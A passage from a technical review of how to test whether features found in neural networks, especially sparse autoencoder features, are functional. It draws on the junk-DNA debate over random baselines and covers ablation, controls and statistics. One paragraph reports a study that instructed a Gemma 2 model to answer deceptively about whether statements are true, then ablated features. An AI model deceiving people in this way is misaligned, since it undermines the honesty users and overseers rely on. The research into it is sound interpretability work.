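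*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment on a small model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the state of the board from the model's activity. Researchers then added a vector that switched a piece from one player to the other in this internal record, and the model's predictions for the next move changed, which showed that the model was using the board information.

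Interventions also need a control. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. Eftekharizadeh then asked whether the models draw on this cue when they explain their answers. In one model, a direction in its activity predicted the cue almost perfectly, and altering it affected the explanation more than altering a random direction did. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cues produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. Eftekharizadeh therefore subtracts the control's effect:

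$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of intervening on the cue's direction, and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of a matched intervention that carries no information about the cue. A positive difference counts only if the two interventions changed the model's activity by similar amounts. If the test fails, the conclusion is "not established", because the model could use the cue in some other way.

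**Altering and performing an operation.** Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions downstream, so researchers who ran only the first experiment would overestimate the region's role in producing song.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports a similar problem with attention heads, the separate units that make up a model's attention step. In the model Qwen2.5, removing five heads made correct answers to sums about clock times about 6.5 times less likely. Restoring the leading head's activity at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, and task information could be read from the heads. On their own, these results suggest that the leading head carries the instruction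 to add or subtract.

Quirke tested this by moving the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The answer to the addition became about 3.4 times as likely. But in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the source prompt's answer became 3.8 times as likely. The head was carrying general context from one prompt to the other, with no sign of a separate instruction to add. Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and none showed a clean transfer of the operation. The method did detect some transferable states that were planted or known in advance, though this doesn't prove it would detect every kind.

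Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an exact condition for when a network performs a stated computation. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ a simpler description of what it computes. For every intervention $i$ that the claim covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\omega$ translates the intervention into the terms of the simple description and $\tau$ does the same for the network's resulting state. In other words, changing the network and then describing the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the description.

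Their example is a small network that checks whether two inputs match, checks whether two others match, and compares the results. If this description is right, the network's activity for the first pair should be interchangeable between inputs, so inserting that activity from a run where the pair matches into a run where it doesn't should flip the final answer. A description of one feature would need to pass tests of this kind, and Hu and colleagues would then ask how that feature's operation depends on other features. In mice, for example, each side of the motor cortex can hold the plan for a movement and restore it to the other side. Researchers discovered this by comparing the effects of silencing one side and silencing both.

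### What training keeps

The claim that training kept a feature because of an operation applies the selected-effect account to a network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes the analogy explicit: a pattern of weights, the numbers a network learns, gets its function from its role in reducing error during training. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares training with evolution more broadly in her 2023 Gradient essay *Interpretability Creationism*. She suggests some of what researchers find in networks may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training, like junk DNA. She notes that training isn't literally evolution.

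Natural selection and training both make many small changes and tend to preserve what works. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) treats the patterns inside a small network as species competing for limited resources, and equations similar to those for competing species fit the patterns' growth quite well. But natural selection acts on random mutations in a population, whereas training usually adjusts one network in a direction calculated to reduce its error. The number of weights also normally stays fixed during training, so nothing corresponds to the growth of the onion's genome.

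Training can leave useless parts in place. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied small models that judge sequences of brackets. Some appeared to keep a crude rule based on the first symbol, which had no detectable effect on familiar sequences but governed their judgments of unfamiliar ones. This happened only in models trained without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay is a little like making each extra base of DNA harmful to the organism that carries it. Graur and colleagues argue that evolution could produce a wholly functional genome only if that harm were considerable, generations were very short and the population were infinite.

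Researchers can investigate why a feature exists by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that a structure should appear at about the same time as the ability it supports. Changing the training gives stronger evidence. Image classifiers performed better when researchers prevented them from developing neurons that respond strongly to only one kind of image, such as cats, even though such neurons look essential.

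A feature may also have been useful for something the researcher didn't measure. Because attention passes information forward, training can favour a feature at one token for its effect on predictions several tokens later, even if it doesn't affect the prediction of the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, developed a way to estimate how much each part of the training signal contributed to a feature.

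A feature's usefulness can change during training, just as DNA can move between Graur's classes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how much the language model OLMo 2 needed a set of components to work out who receives something in a sentence. The score was 50 to 70% for most of training but only 9 to 13% after a final stage on selected data. Conversely, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that some computations that are harmful early in training become useful once other parts of the model have developed.

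Graur and colleagues define function in the present tense, so a DNA sequence that might become useful later is not functional now. Applying the same rule to features would separate the claim that training once favoured a feature from the claim that the model uses it now. Features may also change fastest early in training. Stecher, Radovanović and Sikimić (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found that features in two small models appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. A researcher with only late checkpoints would miss most of this early change. Public models such as Pythia come with checkpoints from throughout training, but companies rarely release them for their own models.

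### Where features differ from DNA

Researchers can do experiments on networks that geneticists can't do on people. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat a run perfectly and alter any number inside it. Testing every base of the human genome would be slow and expensive. Testing every feature also takes computing time, but researchers have less reason to stop at listing what activates each feature. Still, this access doesn't guarantee understanding. Saphra warns that an intervention can put a model into a state unlike any that occurred in training, where it may behave erratically.

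The comparison with biology is weakest on what counts as a part. A segment of DNA exists before anyone looks at it, even if biologists disagree about where a gene or a promoter ends. An SAE feature comes from a second round of training, where the researcher chooses the dictionary size and the penalty on activity. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. Some researchers see this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions whether a network has a single correct set of parts. Different divisions may suit different purposes, as they do in biology.

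Which features an SAE finds also depends partly on chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs repeatedly from different random starting points. Some features reappeared each time, and these contributed most to reproducing the model's activity and preserving its predictions. The features that didn't reappear had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. But these unstable features tended to lie in the same region of the model's activity in every run, so each SAE seems to have divided up a real structure in its own way. For such a feature, "training kept it" is a doubtful claim even if the model uses the region, because the language model's training produced the region but the SAE's training determined how it was divided into features.

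## Checking activity against a random baseline

Estimating how much of the genome is functional takes a number that ENCODE didn't measure, the share of non-functional DNA that is active. Call this share $b$, and let $A$ be the active share of the whole genome. If all functional DNA is active, the functional share is

$$f = \frac{A - b}{1 - b}$$

Suppose $A$ is 0.80. Then about 9% of the genome is functional if $b$ is 0.78, and 75% is functional if $b$ is 0.20. Without an estimate of $b$, the survey is consistent with most of the genome being junk or most of it being functional.

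A random baseline is the activity in a system with no function to find, such as scrambled DNA or an untrained network. Researchers can use it to try to estimate how much activity occurs without function.

### Random DNA in cells

In September 2012, Sean Eddy proposed a Random Genome Project that would make a chromosome of a hundred million random bases, put it into cells and run ENCODE's assays on it. *Random Genome, Naked Genome* (2012), a blog post, called this a null model of genome function and noted that it would be easier to build the random genome on a computer. Researchers have since tried both approaches.

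*Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (White, 2013) describes an early test in which a team placed 1,300 random DNA sequences next to a reporter gene. According to White's account, quoted in the forum thread *Random Control for DNA Function*, most of the sequences changed the gene's activity. But they averaged only about 80 bases, and a reporter assay doesn't show what a long stretch of random DNA would do in a chromosome.

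In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) reversed the order of the bases in a region of about 101,000 bases around the human gene HPRT1. They didn't also swap each base for its partner, which would have produced the other strand of the same DNA. The reversed region has the same proportions of each base and the same pattern of repeats as the normal one, but no gene and no evolved regulatory sequences. They put each version into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells.

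In yeast, the reversed DNA was very active. Its chromatin was open in many places, RNA came from all along it, and it had about three times as many transcription start sites per 100,000 bases as the yeast genome. At four of these start sites, the researchers then inserted a gene that lets yeast grow without the nutrient histidine. The yeast grew in every case, so DNA with no evolutionary history in yeast could drive a working gene.

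In the mouse cells, the reversed DNA was silent in both places where the researchers inserted it. They detected 0 to 4 RNA fragments from it, whereas a typical gene-free stretch of mouse genome of the same length produced 10 to 30. The normal version was active at its usual start site. Reversal turns the pair GC into CG, which is rare in the normal region, and the mouse cells had put a silencing mark on the reversed DNA. A version without CG pairs had less of this mark but was still silent.

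The baseline therefore depends on the cell. Activity that would be unremarkable in yeast is far above the baseline in these mouse cells. In *Mammalian cells repress random DNA that yeast transcribes*, Eddy (2024) discussed the experiments as a version of the Random Genome Project, though the reversed region was a thousandth of the length Eddy had suggested.

### A reversed genome on a computer

Transcription is patchy, so critics objected that a single region of 100,000 bases is too small to set a baseline. Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, avoided this problem by predicting activity across the whole genome instead of measuring it. They used Puffin-D, a neural network that predicts where transcription will start in a DNA sequence. They first tried it on the reversed DNA from the mouse experiment, and it correctly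 predicted no start sites. They then ran it on the human genome and on five scrambled versions of it.

| Version of the genome | Predicted start sites | Share of the real genome's |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2,258,412 | 100% |
| Reversed | 522,771 | 23% |
| Shuffled within each area, keeping the frequencies of neighbouring pairs | 444,570 | 20% |
| Shuffled across the genome, keeping the frequencies of neighbouring pairs | 17,272 | 0.8% |
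| Shuffled within each area, keeping only the frequencies of single bases | 8,498 | 0.4% |
| Shuffled across the genome, keeping only the frequencies of single bases | 101 | 0.004% |

The baseline falls as the scrambling destroys more of the genome's structure. Someone who used only the last method would conclude that nearly all human transcription needs a special explanation. The reversed genome is a stricter comparison, and even there Puffin-D predicts less than a quarter of the real number. Training on human DNA doesn't seem to explain most of this gap, because on three human chromosomes left out of its training data, Puffin-D predicted a start site every 1,969 bases on average, compared with every 5,924 in the reversed genome.

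Adey and colleagues conclude that background noise can't explain most human transcription, but not that this excess is functional. Mutation produces some sequences more often than others, so it may create more start sites than a reversed genome would contain, even without natural selection. The act of transcription may also be useful even if the RNA is not. Ganley, one of the researchers, told Cai (2026, *“Dark” or “Junk”?*) that future tests might limit how much of the excess could be due to mutation, but that separating selection from mutation bias would be very hard for any one transcript.

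Adey and Ganley measured a much higher baseline in a human cell line containing DNA from the plant *Arabidopsis*. *Epigenetic Distribution of Recombinant Plant Chromosome Fragments* reports that these cells kept about 30 million bases of plant DNA for 300 days. According to the blog post *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025), which drew on a New Scientist article about the then unpublished work, the plant's non-coding DNA had about 80% as many start sites per thousand bases as human non-coding DNA. The post presents this as strong evidence that almost all the activity ENCODE found is noise.

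The 80% estimate may be too high, because plant DNA isn't random and some sequences that start transcription in a plant may also do so in human cells. The 23% estimate is too low if mutation bias creates start sites, because non-functional human DNA would then be more active than its reversed copy. Only the 80% estimate comes from measurements in cells.

### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using standard analyses, they found brain regions that predicted social emotions. According to the paper, many interpretability methods, including SAEs and some causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

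Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this for SAEs. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with every grid of weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
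- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for each token every time it appeared

The researchers sampled 100 features per SAE. A language model labelled the features and then used the labels to predict where they fired. Guessing would again score 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Measures of how well the SAEs reproduced the models' activity were often similar for trained and randomised versions.

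The control suggests a reason. In a randomised model, a given token still starts from the same vector each time, and random layers seem to preserve much of that information. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most of the numbers in $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random grid $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions are different but $z$ is the same, so an SAE can still find features that correspond to particular words. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in small experiments that random layers make their inputs sparser, but they don't settle which effect matters more.

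They did find one measure that separated the trained models from the randomised ones. For each feature, they calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. A feature that fires only on "span" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models it tended to stay low. The noise control also had high entropy, however, so a high value doesn't show that a feature is meaningful.

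In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter responding to an early version of the paper argues that single-token features explain the similar scores, because "fires on this token" is the easiest kind of label to get right. The commenter also quotes a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model. When the model's weights were random, the SAE found many single-token features, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. This is consistent with the paper, since Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may find more in trained models but object to treating a high average label score as proof of it.

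### SAEs with random parts

Randomising the model tests whether its training produced the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the model trained and randomised parts of the SAE, which tests whether SAE training finds better features than chance. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, so the SAE could learn only when to use each direction. In another they fixed the encoder's patterns, which largely determine when each feature fires. In a "soft-frozen" version the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

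The results below are for a middle layer of Gemma 2. Concept prediction is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test replaces some feature values for one word with those for another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Its score combines how well the edit makes the intended change with how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

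| SAE | Variation reproduced | Concept prediction | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88, close to the 0.90 for the fully trained one. But the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. Each direction can become

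$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions couldn't move at all, editing became clearly worse.

Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, which overstates the similarity. Across two layers of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reproducing activity in all 30 comparisons, at concept prediction in 21 and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so some of the gaps that weren't statistically significant may also be real. A safer conclusion is that a score of 0.7 on one of these tests means little without the baseline's score for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues present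 the results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

Similar scores can also come from a poor test. Chanin audited a standard set of SAE tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found two that researchers shouldn't use at all. Every SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tried, random or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 in the editing test on a later layer of Gemma 2.

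Artificial data allows a different check because researchers know which features it contains. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs they tested reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

### What a baseline can settle

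Activity at the baseline level isn't evidence of function, since it also occurs where there is no function, but it doesn't rule function out. An SAE could find a feature for the word "green" in a random network, and a trained model might still use such a feature to produce the right hex code. The start sites in the reversed DNA arose by chance, but they could still drive a gene that kept yeast alive.

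A stretch of DNA that is less active than the random baseline may also need explaining. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, point out that random DNA is often active, so evolution may suppress unwanted activity as well as create useful activity.

Function is only one possible explanation for activity above the baseline. In DNA, mutation bias is another. For networks, Heap and colleagues found that trained models were more similar to models with random weights of the same scale than to the same models before training. A researcher who compared a trained model only with its untrained starting point might therefore credit learned features with a difference that comes partly from the size of the weights.

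A comparison with a random baseline also describes features only as a group. If features with good labels are twice as common in a trained model as in a random one, training probably produced some of them, but the comparison doesn't show which ones or whether the model uses them. Testing whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention on that feature, with its own control.

### Choosing and reporting a baseline

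The right baseline depends on the claim. It should remove what the claim is about and keep as much else as possible.

| Claim | What to randomise | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training produced these features | The model's weights | The scale of the weights, the texts and the SAE's settings |
| The SAE's training found better features than chance | The SAE's directions or encoder patterns | The trained model, the texts and the dictionary size |
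| The same features reappear in new SAEs | All the directions in the dictionary | The dictionary size and the length of the vectors |

Features may not reappear across training runs even when an SAE seems to work well. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training, SAEs could appear to have finished learning even though their directions agreed across runs hardly more than random ones. In contrast, when Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an average feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. They defined a close match as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which random directions in a space of that size almost never reach.

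The shuffled genomes gave anywhere from 101 to 522,771 start sites, so a study should use more than one kind of random baseline, including one that preserves simple statistics. Korznikov and colleagues' random directions reproduced 43% of the variation when drawn evenly from all directions, but 57% when drawn to match the spread of the model's real activity.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the baselines on the same data with the same settings, repeating the comparison with several random starting points, and reporting the gap for each test instead of a single pass or fail. Label scores should also be broken down by type of feature, because an average can hide the difference between single-token features and the rest. In an invented example, 62% of features in the trained model and 55% in the randomised one have labels scoring above 0.9, but without single-token features the figures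 are 48% and 9%. A reader could then see that high label scores for single-token features are almost no evidence of what the model learned in training, while the other features are worth testing by intervention.

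## Removing a feature and measuring what changes

An ablation experiment compares two runs of a model on the same text, one as normal and one without a chosen feature. The researcher

1. chooses a behaviour and a set of texts that bring it out, such as questions about colours;
2. runs the model on each text and records the output;
3. runs it again, computes the feature's activation $f_i$ at the layer that the SAE works on, and subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the vector $x$;
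4. lets the later layers run as usual on the altered vector;
5. compares the two outputs and averages the difference over the texts.

To remove a set $S$ of features, the researcher subtracts all their contributions at once:

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$$

The feature has to fire on the chosen texts, because $f_i$ is zero on other texts and the subtraction does nothing. The choice of behaviour matters too. Suppressing Anthropic's Feature A changed the hex code the model gave for green but not its answer about grass, so a researcher who tried only the grass question would have dismissed the feature.

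Subtracting $f_i d_i$ is different from erasing everything in $x$ that lies along the direction $d_i$. In the made-up example with three features, "green" had an activation of 2.6, but $x$ extended 3.1 along the "green" direction. Erasing that direction would remove more than the SAE attributes to "green", and it would alter $x$ even on texts where "green" doesn't fire. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which tested SAE features in Pythia models, began by erasing directions and later switched to subtracting contributions.

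### Replacement values

Subtracting $f_i d_i$ sets the feature's activation to zero. A researcher can also set it to some other value $r$:

$$x' = x + (r - f_i)\, d_i$$

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists three common choices for the replacement value: zero, the average over a set of texts, and the value from one other text. Researchers often call the last choice resampling.

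*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that zero is an arbitrary value for an attention head or a neuron, since there is no reason to think it is the neutral state. This is less of a problem for SAE features, because nearly all of them are at zero on any given token. The average of a rare feature is also close to zero. One that fires on 1% of tokens with a strength of 5 has an average of 0.05, so setting it to zero and setting it to its average give almost the same result. The two methods can differ a lot for a feature that fires nearly everywhere. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared them on sets of attention heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy they caused had correlations of 0.90 to 0.97.

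Resampling can answer a narrower question. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of replacing some of a model's activity on "The Colosseum is in" with its activity on "The Louvre is in". The two texts differ in landmark but not in language or kind of question, so the experiment can find features that represent the landmark. It will miss a feature that represents "this sentence is about a location", because that feature has about the same activation in both texts. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer resampling to replacing activity with zeros or averages, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to states it reaches in normal use.

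Replacing a rare feature's activation with its value on random text is much the same as removing the feature, because that value is usually zero. If the researcher draws the value only from tokens where the feature fires, the experiment tests whether the feature's exact strength matters, not whether its presence does.

### One position or all of them

A feature can fire at several tokens in a text or several places in an image, so the researcher has to decide whether to remove it from one of them or all of them. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried both on a model that identifies aircraft in photographs. The layer Sharma studied represents an image as 49 vectors, one for each square of a seven-by-seven grid. Removing a feature only from the square where it fired most strongly lowered the logit of the correct aircraft by 0.007, averaged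 over eight features. Removing it from all 49 squares lowered the logit by 0.098.

In a language model, attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an experiment that removes features only at the last token would miss any feature that affects the answer from an earlier position. Guo and colleagues removed their features at every position except the first. Removing a feature everywhere gives a better estimate of its total effect, and removing it at one position at a time then helps find where that effect arises.

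### Measuring the difference

Suppose that a model is choosing between two answers, A and B, and that a feature adds 1.2 to the logit of A relative to B. With only two options, the softmax formula reduces to

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

so the probability depends only on the difference between the logits, which is A's lead. The table shows what happens when a researcher removes the feature from two prompts, one where the model is unsure and one where it is confident.

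| | A leads by 1.0 | A leads by 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead after removal | −0.2 | 6.8 |
| Probability of A before | 73.1% | 99.97% |
| Probability of A after | 45.0% | 99.89% |
| KL divergence | 0.16 nats | 0.0004 nats |
| Most likely answer after | B | A |

The feature has the same activation and the same effect on the logits in both prompts, but removing it changes the answer to one prompt and moves the probability by less than 0.1 percentage points on the other. Whether removing the feature changes the answer depends on everything else that affects the two logits. In a real model, later layers may also partly compensate for the removal.

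Of these measures, only the logit difference gives the same effect, 1.2, in both prompts. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of measure can also change which part of a model looks important. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when effects were measured by probability than by logit difference.

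The logit difference has a weakness of its own, because it covers only the answers that the researcher chose. A removal that damages the model in general can shrink A's lead without having anything to do with the question. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ before the removal and $q_t$ its probability afterwards, then

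$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. For the unsure prompt, the sum is $0.731 \ln(0.731/0.450) + 0.269 \ln(0.269/0.550) \approx 0.16$. KL divergence picks up effects that the researcher didn't think to look for, but it doesn't show whether the change helped or harmed the model, and it includes changes unrelated to the behaviour in question.

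Task accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, is easy to understand but changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. If several features support an answer, a researcher who relies on accuracy may credit only the one whose removal happens to change it.

It helps to use several measures together. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed a Gemma 2 model to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true, and then removed sets of features. They recorded how often the answer flipped and checked that the model still answered "True" or "False", which it always did. The KL divergence was 0.11 nats for the set they were most interested in and close to zero for random sets. No answers flipped in two of the twelve categories of statement, perhaps because the model's preferred answer had too large a lead, as in the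 confident prompt above.

### Matched controls

Removing any active feature disturbs the model a little, so a researcher needs a matched control to tell whether an effect is specific to one feature. The control is another feature that fires about as often and as strongly. The researcher removes the control feature in the same way and measures the effect on the same texts.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gave each feature three such controls. It first paired each feature with the next token that was most overrepresented where the feature fired. It then measured the effect of removal on the model's loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a feature paired with token $C$, the score was

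$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\text{other}}}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

Here $\Delta L_C$ is the average rise in loss where $C$ came next, $\Delta L_{\text{other}}$ is the rise everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. A feature passed if its score was above 1.96 and removing it made $C$ harder to predict. About 45% of 405 features passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls.

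More than half of the features failed, but some of them may have a specific effect that the test missed. The study therefore also tested positive controls, which are directions in the model's activity that should affect the prediction of $C$ according to the model's gradients. The test detected 90% of these in the smaller of the study's two models but only 7% in one layer of the larger model, so a failure in that layer is very weak evidence that a feature has no specific effect.

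Many studies compare removing a feature with removing randomly chosen ones. A random feature from a dictionary of thousands is usually inactive on any given text, so removing it does nothing, and showing that the chosen feature has a larger effect proves little. This may be why removing random features in Sharma's study lowered the logit by an average of 0.000. Tiwari and colleagues make a more convincing comparison. One set of 16 features made up 13.9% of the length of the model's activation vector and another made up only 5.7%, yet removing the second set flipped about twice as many answers, which the size of the disturbance can't explain.

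Controls can also be texts or tasks. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for features that contribute to storytelling. They tested the effect of removing these features on stories, other kinds of text, and an elementary science test, where storytelling shouldn't help. They also compared the effect of removing each set of features with the average effect of removing ten random sets of the same size.

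A large effect that survives these controls can still come from the way the SAE divided up the activity. The contributions of different features may partly cancel each other, so that removing one leaves the others unbalanced. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studied features that jointly reproduce one especially strong direction in a model's activity. These features make up about 1% of active features but account for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total effect of ablation. When the researchers left the strong direction intact and removed only the rest of each feature's contribution, they still got 88 to 100% of the damage in the four models they checked. This result is consistent with lost cancellation.

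### Testing many features

If a researcher tests 1,000 features that do nothing and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 will pass. If another 20 features have real effects and all pass, most of the accepted features will be false alarms.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this. The researcher computes a p-value for each of the $m$ features, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the feature does nothing, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The researcher then finds the largest $k$ for which

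$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

and accepts the first $k$ features. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false alarms among the accepted features is at most $q$. With 1,000 features and $q = 0.05$, a single accepted feature would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less, but if 20 features pass together, the limit for the last of them is 0.001. Guo and colleagues used this procedure when selecting features by their activity.

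*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports its scores without a correction of this kind, but chance can't account for how many are high. If none of the 405 features had a specific effect, about 10 of them (2.5%) should still score above 1.96, but 183 did.

The largest measured effects of features tend to be partly due to chance, so they will look smaller on new texts. Guo and colleagues therefore chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755. A researcher who can choose among replacement values, positions and measures after seeing the results has many more ways to find an effect by chance. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) guarded against this by fixing its pass threshold and main comparisons before running its tests.

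### Keeping the reconstruction error the same

There are two sound ways to remove an SAE feature. The first is to subtract $f_i d_i$ from the original vector $x$ and compare the result with the unmodified model, so that both runs contain the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. The second, which Sharma used, is to run the model on the SAE's reconstruction without the feature, $\hat{x} - f_i d_i$, and compare this with a run on the full reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so that neither run contains $\varepsilon$.

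The mistake is to compare a run on $\hat{x} - f_i d_i$ with the unmodified model. If $E(v)$ is the model's error when the vector at this layer is $v$, the measured effect is then

$$E(\hat{x} - f_i d_i) - E(x) = \underbrace{E(\hat{x} - f_i d_i) - E(\hat{x})}_{\text{removing the feature}} + \underbrace{E(\hat{x}) - E(x)}_{\text{swapping in the SAE}}$$

The second part doesn't depend on which feature is removed, and it can be much larger than the first. For the SAE that Tiwari and colleagues used, reconstructions have an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original vectors. At that similarity, the reconstruction error is at least $\sqrt{1 - 0.89^2} \approx 46\%$ as long as the original vector, about eight times the 5.7% they removed with their 16 features. They avoided this problem by subtracting from $x$ itself.

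Swapping in an SAE usually makes a model worse, but not always. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that one standard type of SAE raised a model's loss by 0.10, while its own design lowered the loss by 0.20. With the second SAE, removing a feature could raise the loss by 0.15 and still leave it 0.05 lower than in the unmodified model, so the feature would appear harmful if the unmodified model were the baseline.

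### The Chronos study

This problem probably affects *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026), which studies Chronos, a model that forecasts series of numbers such as sensor readings. Mishra trained SAEs with 8,192 features each at six points in the model. At three of those points, all in the encoder (the half of the model that reads the past values), Mishra removed features one at a time and measured the effect on the continuous ranked probability score, an error measure for forecasts that give probabilities, where lower is better. All 392 removals made the forecasts worse, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature contains information that the model uses.

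Mishra also labelled features by comparing their activity with known properties of artificial series, such as trends, seasonal cycles and sudden jumps. The last column below shows the error when Mishra removed features cumulatively, from the start of the sequence to the end.

| Encoder block | Features tested | Median rise in error | Largest rise | Features with labels | Error during joint removal |
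|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (early) | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 4.9% | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 (middle) | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 25.8% | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 (final) | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 59.8% | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, longer run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 59.8% | 3.59 to 3.58 |

Labels were most common in the final block, where the largest effect of removing a single feature was smaller than in any other block. Mishra concludes that easily interpreted features and important features tend to be in different layers. However, the median harm from removing a feature was greatest in the final block, which doesn't fit this conclusion.

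The longer run gave the strangest result. Removing any one of 200 features raised the error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, but removing all 200 together left the error unchanged. If each feature independently lowered the error by about 2.37, removing all 200 should raise it more than removing one.

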